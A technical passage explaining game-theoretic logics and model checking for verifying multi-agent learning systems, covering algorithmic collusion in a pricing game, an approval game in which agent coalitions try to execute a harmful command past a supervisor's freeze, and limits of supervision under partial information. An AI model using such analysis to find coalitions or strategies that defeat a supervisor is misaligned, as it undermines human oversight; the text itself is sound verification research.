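# Verifying strategic properties of interacting learning agents with game-theoretic logics

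## Agents, strategies and model checking

Game-theoretic logics are formal languages for stating what groups of agents can bring about in a shared system. Computer scientists use these logics with model checkers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula holds in a mathematical model of a system. Engineers have long used model checking to find errors in hardware and communication protocols. Researchers now also apply it to learning agents, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer.

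Learning agents often share a system with other learning agents. Two pricing programs may compete for the same customers, or a fleet of drones may share the same airspace. Agents that look harmless when tested alone could still keep prices high or crash when they interact. Three families of methods address this problem. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describes what a group can guarantee whatever the other agents do, model checking of stochastic games adds probabilities, and equilibrium verification covers what happens when every agent pursues its own goal. It is harder to establish whether any of these methods can certify that trained agents do not collude, or that no group of agents can cause harm. All three build on the same few definitions.

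### States, joint actions and strategies

An agent, or player, is any component of the system that chooses actions. A state describes the whole system at one moment, at the level of detail the modeller chooses. In a concurrent game, all agents choose at once, and their combined choice, called the joint action, determines the next state. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) define such a game by a finite set of players, a finite set of states, the basic facts ("propositions") true in each state, the moves available to each player in each state, and a function that gives the next state for every joint action. They intended these games to model what they call open systems, whose behaviour depends on both their own state and the environment's choices.

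A small pricing game will serve as the example throughout. Two sellers offer the same product. In each round each seller charges High or Low without seeing the other's choice, and the round pays as follows, with seller 1's payoff first:

| | Seller 2 charges High | Seller 2 charges Low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges High | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Seller 1 charges Low | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Modelling this example as a concurrent game takes five states: a start state and one state for each pair of prices the sellers may have charged in the last round. Each state allows four joint actions, so there are 20 transitions. The buyers are not players, although they pay the high price when both sellers charge High.

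A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or a probability for each action, after every history the agent can observe. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) classifies strategies by whether they randomise and by how much they remember. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. "Charge what the rival charged last time, and High at the start" is memoryless here because the state records the last prices. "After an undercut, charge Low for exactly two rounds and then return to High" requires memory. If the rival also charges Low, the state is the same after one round of punishment as after two, so the seller needs a counter to tell them apart.

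A trained agent's policy is the strategy it actually follows, and a frozen policy is one that no longer changes through learning. A coalition is any set of agents considered as acting together, whether or not they communicate. Seller 1 alone is a coalition, as is the pair of sellers.

### Describing what happens over time

Once every agent has a strategy, the game follows a path, which is an infinite sequence of states. If the game involves chance, many paths are possible, and each set of paths has a probability. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed describing the required behaviour of programs in linear temporal logic, a language for properties of paths. Its formulas combine "not", "and" and "or" with operators for time. Let *high* be the proposition that both sellers charged High in the last round.

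- X *high* ("next") holds if *high* is true in the next state.
- G ¬*high* ("always") holds if *high* is false in every state of the path, so the sellers never both charge High.
- F *high* ("eventually") holds if *high* is true in at least one state.
- *p* U *q* ("until") holds if *q* becomes true at some point and *p* is true at every point before that.

"Until" is stricter than in everyday English because its second condition must eventually hold. A robot that drives around safely forever without reaching the goal violates ¬*collision* U *goal*. The other two long-range operators are shorthand, with F *p* standing for *true* U *p* and G *p* for ¬F ¬*p*.

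Nesting the operators allows finer distinctions. F G *high* means that from some round onward both sellers always charge High. G F *high* means that they keep returning to High together, perhaps with price wars in between. A regulator might care a lot about which of these a formula rules out.

### Model checking

Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a model satisfies a formula. In the simplest case, the algorithm checks whether a system can ever reach a harmful state. It starts with the set of harmful states and repeatedly adds every state from which some joint action leads into the set, until the set stops growing. The set must stop growing because there are finitely many states. The system can reach a harmful state if and only if the final set contains the initial state.

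Unlike testing, model checking examines every possible behaviour of the model. Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, counts this exhaustiveness among the method's traditional strengths, because it can find rare faulty behaviours or prove that there are none. A million simulated runs without an accident do not rule out an accident in later runs. However, a proof obtained by model checking applies only to the model.

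For probabilistic systems, the formula usually includes a probability bound. For example, P≥0.99(¬*collision* U *goal*) requires a probability of at least 0.99 that the robot reaches its goal without colliding on the way. A probabilistic model checker such as Storm or PRISM calculates that probability from the whole model, up to a small numerical error, whereas a simulation would only estimate it.

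With *high* as the harm, the backward search on the pricing game finishes almost at once, because the joint action (High, High) leads to harm from every state. The result that harm is possible is correct but nearly useless, since it only means that two sellers who can charge High might do so.

### Three questions about the same two sellers

ATL is the language for asking what a group of agents can force, regardless of their preferences. Seller 1 cannot force *high* alone, because seller 2 can always charge Low, but the two sellers can force it together by both charging High. Seller 1 can guarantee itself at least 3 per round by charging Low, which pays 3 or 8 depending on seller 2's price.

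When each agent pursues its own goal, the usual tool is the Nash equilibrium, a strategy for each agent such that none gains by changing only its own. In a single round, if seller 2 charges High, seller 1 earns 6 from High and 8 from Low. If seller 2 charges Low, seller 1 earns 1 from High and 3 from Low. Seller 1 therefore earns 2 more by charging Low whatever seller 2 charges, and by symmetry the same holds for seller 2. A seller who randomises, charging High with probability *p*, loses 2*p* on average compared with always charging Low. The only equilibrium of one round is thus for both sellers to charge Low, which earns each of them half of what they would earn if both charged High.

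That result is for one round. Repetition can make High prices stable too, which allows collusion. In *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) study the general problem, where the game goes on forever and each player has either a temporal formula as its goal or an average payoff to maximise. They ask whether some equilibrium produces a path with a given property.

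The last question is what these particular trained policies do. The payoff table does not settle this, because nothing guarantees that the policies have reached an equilibrium when training stops. Two sellers could charge High in every round only because neither tried undercutting often enough to learn that it is profitable. Answering the question requires a model that includes the policies themselves.

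### How a trained policy enters a model

A trained policy is typically a neural network, which a model checker cannot process directly as it would a list of transitions. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, describes a simple solution. Starting in the initial state, the method queries the network for its action and adds to the model only the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this in each new state until it finds no new ones. The resulting model contains exactly the behavior possible under the policy. The size of the network hardly matters, because the method uses only the network's outputs.

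If the policy randomises, the model needs its probabilities as well. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, weight each transition by how often the policy chooses the action behind it:

P(s → s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′. In the paper's example, the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from A to B with probability 0.2, so the move from A to B has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

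Keeping only the policy's most likely action in each state saves work, but it can change the result of the check. Gross and Spieker compared this smaller model with one that keeps every action the policy might take, using an abstraction of a video game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. For the same network, the probability of ever being hit was 0 in the smaller model and 1 in the full one. Someone who checked only the smaller model would therefore have certified a policy that is sure to fail. The results presumably differ because the unlikely actions add up over a long climb.

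The method extends to several agents. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, combined separately trained networks into one joint policy for games in which the agents take turns. In each state, the code checks whose turn it is and queries that agent's network. For three agents collecting coins on a 4×4 grid, the model had 199 states and the probability of a collision was 0.36. For the endgame of a Pokémon battle, the model with the policies built in had 6,720 states, while an attempt to build the model without them ran out of memory at more than 31 million. But the analysis of a full battle did not finish within 24 hours. When agents move at the same time, as the sellers do, one queries every agent's network in each state and, if the agents randomise independently, multiplies the probabilities of their actions.

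*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this scheme to language models used as policies. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) instead replace each drone's network with a decision tree that imitates it, which they can translate directly into a model.

Querying the policy state by state works only under three conditions, which real systems may not meet. The states and actions must be discrete. The policy must be frozen, because an agent whose rivals are still learning faces an environment that keeps changing, as *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* (2022) points out. The policy must also depend on the current state alone. An agent with memory can meet this last condition if its memory, such as the two-round punisher's counter, is made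 part of the state, but the number of states then grows with everything the agent might remember. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) still lists policies with memory and systems of several agents as open challenges. The most mature tools it covers check one decision at a time, and a policy can pass that check at every step and still end in an accident many steps later.

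### Whose policies are fixed

The modeller need not build every agent's policy into the model, and the kind of mathematics needed depends on which policies are fixed.

If all policies are fixed, the model is a Markov chain, in which each state has exactly one probability distribution over next states. If only the policies of agents outside the coalition are fixed, the model is a Markov decision process, in which the coalition acts as a single decision-maker and its action in each state determines the distribution over next states. This treatment assumes that the coalition's members can coordinate perfectly. If no policies are fixed, the model is a game between the coalition and all other agents. The general form is the concurrent stochastic game, in which the agents' joint action determines a probability distribution over next states.

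Suppose both sellers have learned the same policy. Each charges High with probability 0.9 in the first round and after any round in which both charged High, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. The sellers choose independently in each round. How likely are both to charge High in each of the first three rounds?

| Fixed policies | Model | What one computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' | Markov chain | the probability itself | 0.81³ ≈ 0.53 |
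| Seller 2's only | Markov decision process for seller 1 | the maximum over seller 1's strategies | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 |
| None, coalition is seller 1 | Game | the best that seller 1 can guarantee against every strategy of seller 2 | 0 |
| None, coalition is both sellers | Game with no opponents left | the maximum over joint strategies | 1 |

There are therefore four defensible answers to what seemed to be a single question. The 0 in the table is the one most likely to mislead, because a group's inability to force an outcome is no evidence that the outcome will not occur. Seller 1 cannot guarantee even one round of joint High prices, but under the policies actually in place, three such rounds in a row are more likely than not.

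The figure of 0.73 is an upper bound for any policy seller 1 might have, so it still holds if seller 1's owner retrains or replaces the program, as long as seller 2 stays the same. The same decision process also gives seller 1's best reply to seller 2. Always charging Low earns 4 per round in the long run, and always charging High earns about 4.33, even though Low pays more in any single round. Retraining seller 2 may change both the upper bound and the best reply.

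## Alternating-time temporal logic and what a coalition can force

ATL attaches a coalition to each statement about the future. If C is a set of agents, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *harm* means the members of C have strategies that lead to harm whatever the other agents do. In the pricing game, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F *high* is false and ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩F *high* is true.

Alur and colleagues start from propositions and combine them with "not" and "or". For any coalition C and any formulas φ and ψ, they then allow three more kinds of formula:

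- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ means that C can make φ true in the next state.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ means that C can keep φ true forever.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ) means that C can make ψ true at some point and keep φ true until then.

As before, "eventually" is shorthand, and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ means ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(*true* U φ). Every temporal operator must have a coalition directly in front of it, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G F φ is not an ATL formula.

The meaning of "can" is defined in terms of strategies. Let σ be a choice of one strategy for each member of C, and let out(q, σ) be the set of all paths from state q that are possible when the members of C follow σ and the other agents do anything. Then ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ is true at q if and only if there is some σ for which φ holds in every state of every path in out(q, σ). The other operators work the same way. This standard is demanding because C has to commit first, and its plan must work even against responses that are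 unlikely or that would hurt the agents who make them.

The empty coalition controls nothing, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G φ means that φ always holds on every path. If C contains every agent, no one can oppose it, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ means only that φ is possible. Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference between what is possible and what an agent can force with a shared-memory protocol that should never lock a processor out permanently. An older specification required only that there always be a path to processor *a* reading and writing, but following that path might depend on the other processors' cooperation. The ATL formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨*a*⟩⟩F *read* ∧ ⟨⟨*a*⟩⟩F *write*) requires that *a* can always get access by itself.

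### The approval game

Suppose that three agents, *a*, *b* and *c*, can approve a harmful command, and a supervisor *s* can block it. The system starts in the state *idle*. In each round, *a*, *b* and *c* each approve or wait. If at least two approve in the same round, the system moves from *idle* to *armed*, or from *armed* to *executed*. But in *armed*, *s* chooses at the same time whether to freeze the system, and if it does, the system moves to *frozen* regardless of the approvals. If fewer than two agents approve and *s* does not freeze the system, it stays in its current state. The system never leaves *executed* or *frozen*.

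The algorithm for ATL rests on one operation. Pre(C, Z) is the set of states in which C has a joint action that takes the system into the set Z in the next step, whatever the other agents choose. To find the states where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *executed* is true, start with Z₀ = {*executed*} and repeat

Zᵢ₊₁ = Zᵢ ∪ Pre(C, Zᵢ)

until the set stops growing. The final set is a fixed point, meaning that another round would not change it. This is almost the same backward search as for reachable harm. The difference is that a state now enters the set only if C can force the step, whereas before any joint action would do.

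For C = {*a*, *b*}, no joint action leads from *idle* to *executed* in one step. From *armed*, both can approve, but *s* might freeze the system. Pre therefore adds nothing, and the search stops with {*executed*}. Since *idle* is not in the set, *a* and *b* cannot guarantee execution from there.

Adding the supervisor gives C = {*a*, *b*, *s*}. From *armed*, if *a* and *b* approve and *s* does not freeze, the system moves to *executed* whatever *c* does, so *armed* joins the set. From *idle*, *a* and *b* can force the system into *armed*, so *idle* joins too. The set now contains every state except *frozen*, so this coalition can guarantee execution from the start.

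To check an "always" formula such as ⟨⟨*s*⟩⟩G ¬*executed*, the search starts with all states except *executed* and removes any state from which *s* cannot keep the system inside the set. From *idle*, the next state is *idle* or *armed*, both in the set. From *armed*, *s* can freeze, and *frozen* never changes. No state is removed, so *s* alone can prevent execution from any state in which it has not already happened.

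Running the same searches from *idle* for other coalitions gives this table:

| Coalition | Can force *armed* | Can force *executed* | Can prevent *executed* forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | no | no | no |
| {*s*} | no | no | yes |
| {*a*, *b*} | yes | no | yes |
| {*a*, *s*} | no | no | yes |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | yes | no | yes |
| {*a*, *b*, *s*} | yes | yes | yes |

The coalition {*a*, *b*, *s*} can force execution although no single agent can, so checking the agents one at a time would miss it. Alur and colleagues make the general point that a property can hold in all circumstances only if no component can violate it alone, but that this condition is not sufficient. With *n* agents there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so a safety claim has to specify which ones it covers.

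The search also produces a strategy. In each state that Pre adds, C plays the joint action that qualified the state. This action depends only on the current state, so memoryless strategies in ATL can force everything that strategies with memory can. For nested formulas, the algorithm works from the inside out and treats each finished part as a new proposition. It can check ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(*armed* → ⟨⟨*s*⟩⟩G ¬*executed*) this way. The formula is true here because, whatever has happened so far, the supervisor can still stop an armed command.

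As in the pricing game, an outcome that a coalition cannot force may still occur. If the supervisor's policy never freezes anything, *a* and *b* will succeed every time they try. The check on *s* shows only that the design gives the supervisor enough power to stop them.

### When neither side can force the outcome

"C cannot force φ" does not imply "the others can prevent φ", although both are true of {*a*, *b*} and execution in the approval game.

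Matching pennies is the standard example of a game in which one player cannot force an outcome and the other cannot prevent it. Two players each show heads or tails at the same time, and *match* is true in the next state if they show the same side. Player 1 cannot force a match because player 2 might show the other side, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X *match* is false. Player 2 cannot prevent a match because player 1 might show the same side, so ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X ¬*match* is also false. Similarly, if a supervisor can watch only one of two channels while an attacker picks one, neither has a plan that is sure to succeed.

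Player 2 does have a good reply to each choice of player 1, but this would help only if player 2 could see that choice first. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, call such a set of replies a "co-strategy". They also found that an earlier proof about the complexity of ATL was wrong because its algorithm treated one side's failure as the other side's success. That treatment is correct in games where the agents take turns, because either C can force φ or the remaining agents can force ¬φ.

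When agents move simultaneously and ⟨⟨*a*, *b*⟩⟩F *executed* is false, one should also check ⟨⟨*c*, *s*⟩⟩G ¬*executed* before concluding that the other agents have a defence. If both formulas are false, the outcome depends on guessing, and the natural next step is to let the players randomise. Player 1 can secure a match with probability ½ by tossing a coin, but ATL cannot express this.

### Longer goals and named strategies

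ATL\* drops the rule that every temporal operator needs its own coalition. After ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ it allows any formula of linear temporal logic, such as the G F and F G combinations. This makes conditional guarantees possible. Let *high₂* be true if seller 2 charged High in the last round. Then

⟨⟨1⟩⟩(G F *high₂* → G F *high*)

means that seller 1 can make joint High prices keep coming back, provided that seller 2 keeps returning to High. It is true, since seller 1 can simply charge High in every round. Alur and colleagues show that ATL cannot express a guarantee of this form. Their example is an agent that can ensure infinitely many grants if there are infinitely many requests.

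The original ATL cannot express even some simple safety properties. Suppose the supervisor should be able to ensure that the command is never executed before a sign-off. This holds if the command is never executed at all or if the sign-off comes first. Checking separately whether *s* can force each of these outcomes is not enough, because *s* may be able to guarantee that one of them happens without controlling which. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that "next", "always" and "until" with a coalition in front cannot express such properties in general. Adding a "release" operator makes them expressible without making model checking any harder.

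Another limitation is that ATL formulas cannot name strategies. Each new coalition in a nested formula chooses its strategies again, and its members drop any they were following. For example, ⟨⟨*a*, *b*⟩⟩G ⟨⟨*a*, *b*, *s*⟩⟩F *executed* is true at *idle*. To satisfy the outer part, *a* and *b* can wait forever, which keeps the system in *idle*, where the inner part is true. But the inner part is true only because *a* and *b* could stop waiting. If they kept to their outer strategy, nobody could ever execute the command.

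Strategy logic solves this by treating strategies as objects with names. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced it in 2007 for two players who take turns. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extended it to any number of agents acting at once. In a simplified notation, ∃x means "there is a strategy x", ∀x means "for every strategy x", and (*a*, x) means that agent *a* follows x. The ATL formula ⟨⟨*a*, *b*⟩⟩F *executed* becomes

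∃x ∃y ∀z ∀w (*a*, x)(*b*, y)(*c*, z)(*s*, w) F *executed*

ATL always quantifies over the coalition's strategies first, with ∃, and then over everyone else's, with ∀. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) relies on this order when it uses strategy logic to check whether one side of a debate has a winning strategy.

Strategy logic also allows other quantifier orders. In matching pennies, ∃x ∀y (1, x)(2, y) X *match* is false, but ∀y ∃x (1, x)(2, y) X *match* is true because player 1's strategy can then depend on player 2's. Agents can also share a strategy. The formula ∀x (1, x)(2, x) X *match* is true because two players who follow the same deterministic strategy always show the same side. Strategy logic therefore suits systems that run several copies of one policy, which can coordinate without communicating.

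Most importantly for what follows, strategy logic can express Nash equilibrium. Suppose that each agent *i* has a goal ψᵢ, written in temporal logic, which it either achieves or does not. Mogavero and colleagues express the existence of an equilibrium as follows, in the simplified notation:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ (1, x₁) … (n, xₙ) ⋀ᵢ [ (∃y (i, y) ψᵢ) → ψᵢ ]

The first part of the formula gives every agent a strategy, and the big ∧ requires the bracketed condition to hold for each agent *i*. Inside the bracket, (i, y) replaces agent *i*'s strategy and leaves the others in place. The condition is that if agent *i* could achieve its goal by changing only its own strategy, it already achieves that goal. ATL cannot express this because ⟨⟨i⟩⟩ would release all the other agents from their strategies.

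In the approval game, suppose *a*, *b* and *c* want the command executed and *s* wants it never executed. If the command is executed, *s* could have achieved its goal by freezing, so no equilibrium leads to execution. Now suppose *s* wants execution too. Some equilibria then lead to execution, but in another, *a*, *b* and *c* all wait forever. No agent achieves its goal in that equilibrium, but none can do better by changing its strategy alone, because one approval is never enough.

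Adding F *harm* to the condition tests whether some equilibrium leads to harm. The formula covers only deterministic strategies and goals that are either met or not. The pricing game needs quantitative goals, because a seller compares 6 with 8. Practical algorithms for equilibria use more direct methods than general strategy logic.

### What a check costs

On a model with *m* transitions, the ATL algorithm takes time proportional to *m* · *l* for a formula of length *l*. Because *m* counts every joint action in every state, it can be large even when the model has few states. The approval game has four states and 8 + 16 + 1 + 1 = 26 transitions. With 20 approving agents instead of three, it would still have four states but more than three million transitions.

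Nobody would write such a model out as a table. A compact description of what happens in *armed* needs only three rules, tried in order:

1. If *s* freezes, go to *frozen*.
2. Otherwise, if at least two agents approve, go to *executed*.
3. Otherwise, stay in *armed*.

With 20 agents, the condition in the second rule is a list of 190 pairs. But this compact input gives the algorithm no table of results to look up, so to calculate Pre it must find a choice for the coalition that works for all choices of the others. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that this raises the complexity of ATL from PTIME-complete to Δ₃ᵖ-complete. Problems in Δ₃ᵖ can be solved in polynomial time with an imaginary solver for "there is a choice such that for all replies" questions. Under standard assumptions, the hardest of them have no polynomial-time algorithm without it. The two results are consistent because each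 measures running time against the length of its own input, and the table can be exponentially longer than the rules.

The table below lists the main results for agents who see the whole state. Partial observation makes the problem much harder.

| Logic | Form of the model | Complexity of model checking |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | full table of transitions | PTIME-complete |
| ATL | each action is a set of allowed next states | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
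| ATL | list of rules | Δ₃ᵖ-complete |
| ATL\* | any of these three | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy logic, one goal at a time | full table | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy logic | full table | non-elementary |

The class Δ₂ᵖ is defined like Δ₃ᵖ, but with a weaker solver that handles problems in NP. A problem in 2EXPTIME may take doubly exponential time, which is 2^(2^p(n)) for some polynomial p in the input size n. For ATL\*, the formula accounts for most of this time, so the encoding of the model makes no difference.

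Non-elementary complexity is worse still, because no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. The tower grows with the number of switches between ∃ and ∀ in the formula. The Nash equilibrium formula has only one such switch however many agents there are, so it is far from the worst case. The one-goal fragment is easier to check and contains all of ATL\*, but it excludes the equilibrium formula because that formula compares what happens under several assignments of strategies.

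If the formula is fixed and the model is written out in full, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model for every logic in the table. But in Alur and colleagues' algorithm for ATL\*, the degree of that polynomial grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

Defining states by variables also makes a description shorter. A system with 30 on/off variables can have more than a billion states, so an algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the table is exponential in the size of the description. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) traces research on this problem back to van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, who studied ATL for the modelling language of Mocha, an early ATL model checker.

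### ATL\*AS, a model checker for ATL\*

Checking ATL\* formulas long required a tool for one-goal strategy logic. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, October 2025) presented the first model checker built for full ATL\*.

To check ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ, the tool first translates the temporal formula ψ into a parity automaton, a machine that reads a path state by state and assigns each step a number called a priority. The path satisfies ψ if and only if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For G F *high*, two priorities are enough, 0 when *high* is true and 1 otherwise. The smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is then 0 if *high* is true infinitely often, and 1 if it is not.

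The tool then combines the automaton with the concurrent game to form a two-player parity game. Each round becomes two moves, in which the coalition picks its joint action and then the opponents, who can see it, pick theirs. These actions determine the next state and priority. The coalition wins if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and it can win from exactly those states where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true. Letting the opponents move second preserves the meaning of ATL\*. In matching pennies, for example, whichever player the formula names moves first and loses.

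A separate solver handles systems that stop after finitely many steps. It can use simpler automata and was often several orders of magnitude faster in the reported tests. Both solvers store sets of states as compressed logical functions instead of listing them. The benefit of this was tested on a model of agents and a counter, by checking whether an agent can make the counter reach its maximum. For finite runs, a version that listed every state took more than 27 hours on nearly 500,000 states. The compressed version handled more than three million in under an hour and a half, on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory.

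Long formulas limited the tool more severely. On a model with only about 1,000 states, the authors checked nested formulas about the counter taking the values 1 through *n*. The running time grew slowly up to *n* = 11 and exponentially after that. From *n* = 19, all three programs that the tool uses to build automata for finite runs ran out of resources. This fits the theory, in which the formula accounts for most of the computation.

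The comparison of the parity-game solver with MCMAS-SL[1G], the existing tool for one-goal strategy logic, used a scheduler that shares one resource among several processes. The formula required that each process can ensure it never waits forever.

| Processes | States | Time with MCMAS-SL[1G] | Time with ATL\*AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.15 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 3 | 21 | 4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
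| 4 | 49 | 3.9 minutes | 3.2 seconds |
| 5 | 113 | 72 minutes | 6.9 seconds |
| 6 | 257 | 16.9 hours | 21.4 seconds |

The new tool's claimed advantage is up to four orders of magnitude, but the largest gap in the reported results, with six processes, is a factor of about 2,800. That is still a big improvement, but the largest model in this comparison has 257 states. The tests with millions of states used the solver for finite runs and a very short formula, so they are weak evidence about how well the tool handles infinite runs and complex goals.

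The cybersecurity scenario is closer to the kind of system for which one might want a guarantee. An attacker moves among five servers, scanning for weaknesses, breaking in and raising its access rights. Two defenders with a shared budget can monitor a server, remove intruders or restore the server completely. For the attacker's goals, the solver for finite runs handled models with more than a million states in under an hour. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also searched for the smallest budget with which the defenders can guarantee

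⟨⟨D₁, D₂⟩⟩F G ¬*compromised*

in an attack of ten steps. The answer was between 10 and 14 units, depending on which of four rules the defenders use to turn warning signs into a level of suspicion.

Simulation could not give an exact minimum like this, but evaluating the formula on finite paths weakens it as a security guarantee. On a finite path, F G ¬*compromised* is true whenever the server is clean in the last state. A defence that lets the attacker in at step 5 and removes it by step 10 therefore passes, even though the attacker may have copied the data in between. A stricter formula, with G in place of F G, would rule out such a defence and might require a larger budget.

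Real defenders see only warning signs, whereas ATL\* assumes that every agent sees the whole state. The model approximates this limited view by using suspicion levels to restrict which actions a defender may take. But a defender's choice among the permitted actions can still depend on facts it could not observe, such as where the attacker is, so the true minimum budgets may be higher.

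## Ability under limited information and memory

If two states look the same to an agent, any plan it can carry out must prescribe the same action in both. Logicians call such a plan a uniform strategy. Ordinary ATL also allows non-uniform strategies, so it credits agents with abilities they lack.

Suppose an intruder is behind one of two doors, and a guard *g* has time to lock only one of them. The system is in state L if the intruder is behind the left door and in state R if it is behind the right one. Let *caught* be true in the next state if the guard locks the intruder's door. Ordinary ATL makes ⟨⟨*g*⟩⟩X *caught* true in both states, because the backward search picks a winning action for each state separately, locking the left door in L and the right door in R. But the guard cannot tell the states apart, so it has to choose the same action in both, and neither action wins in both.

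Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, give the example of a robber who does not know the code of a safe. The rule "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001", and so on, is a valid function from states to actions, but the robber cannot follow it.

Requiring uniform strategies does not fully solve the problem. If the intruder is in fact on the left, "lock the left door" is a uniform strategy, and it wins from the actual state. The guard even knows that some uniform strategy wins, since there is one for each state it considers possible. It still does not know which one to use. Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability, from strongest to weakest:

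1. The agent has a winning uniform strategy and knows which one it is.
2. The agent knows only that some uniform strategy wins.
3. A winning uniform strategy exists, but the agent may not know this.
4. The agent may happen to behave in a way that wins, even if no uniform strategy describes that behaviour.

The guard has the second level of ability, knowing that a winning strategy exists, but not the first, knowing which strategy wins. The two levels differ in the order of their quantifiers. The first requires one strategy that works from every state the agent cannot distinguish from the current one, whereas the second allows a different strategy for each of those states. For coalitions, the usual definition requires a strategy that works from every state that at least one member considers possible. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (Tabatabaei and Jamroga, 2023) also adopts this definition.

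A supervisor should have the first level of ability, because a defence is of little use if nobody can identify it. Proving that a suspected attacker lacks the first level is weak reassurance, because the attacker could still succeed by guessing, just as the robber could guess the code without knowing it.

### What memory changes

In ATL, memory can affect what a coalition can force when information is limited, but not when it is full. Suppose a light above the intruder's door flashes once, before the guard can lock anything. A guard that remembers the flash can catch the intruder, while a memoryless guard still cannot tell the two states apart.

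There are only finitely many memoryless strategies, so an algorithm can guess a uniform one, delete every transition that conflicts with it, and check what remains in polynomial time. Jamroga and Dix proved in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete* that model checking ATL for memoryless agents with limited information is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, correcting their own earlier claim.

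An agent with perfect recall can base its action on everything it has observed so far. Two histories look the same to it if they have the same length and look the same at every step. Malvone (2023), in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, collects the main results:

| Logic | Memory | Full information | Limited information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | none | PTIME-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
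| ATL | perfect recall | PTIME-complete | undecidable |
| ATL\* | none | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL\* | perfect recall | 2EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

Problems in PSPACE can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. Model checking is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and formula. Alur and colleagues announced that model checking is undecidable for ATL with perfect recall and limited information, relying on unpublished work by Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave the first formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

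The proof translates any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape, into a game with three agents. In this game, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G *ok* is true if and only if the machine never halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, so none can decide whether this formula is true in an arbitrary game of this kind.

A game with finitely many states can simulate an unlimited tape by spreading the tape over many possible histories. Agent 3's choices split the game into branches, each representing one tape cell or a separator between two cells. Together, the histories of a given length encode the whole tape.

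Agents 1 and 2 must update this tape correctly, because any wrong action leads to an error state where *ok* is false. Suppose the machine is about to move right. In the history for the cell under the machine's head, agent 1's only safe action is to name this move. The history for the separator to the right looks the same to agent 1, so it must take the same action there. Agent 2 must then name the move too. The separator's history looks to agent 2 like that of the next cell, so the move takes effect in that cell as well. Uniformity carries information from one branch to another in this way. If the machine halts, the agents run out of safe actions.

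The construction depends on two coalition members who observe different things, but the strategies that agents 1 and 2 need are simple to compute. Dima and Ţiplea conclude that limited information is the main cause of the undecidability.

Several restrictions make the problem decidable again. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (2018) shows that one is hierarchical information, where the agents can be ranked so that each observes everything the next one observes. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) also mentions systems in which all actions are public. A third option is to limit the size of strategies to a bound fixed in advance. Requiring only that strategies be finite leaves the problem undecidable, according to *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018).

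### Hidden communication

A card game from Jamroga and Ågotnes shows how much a little communication can change. Robots *a* and *b* each receive one card from a deck of an ace, a king and a queen, and each sees only its own card. The ace beats the king and queen, and the king beats the queen. Robot *a* can then swap its card for the one left in the deck. At the same time, *b* can change the rules so that the queen beats the ace. The robots win as a team if *a* ends up with the better card.

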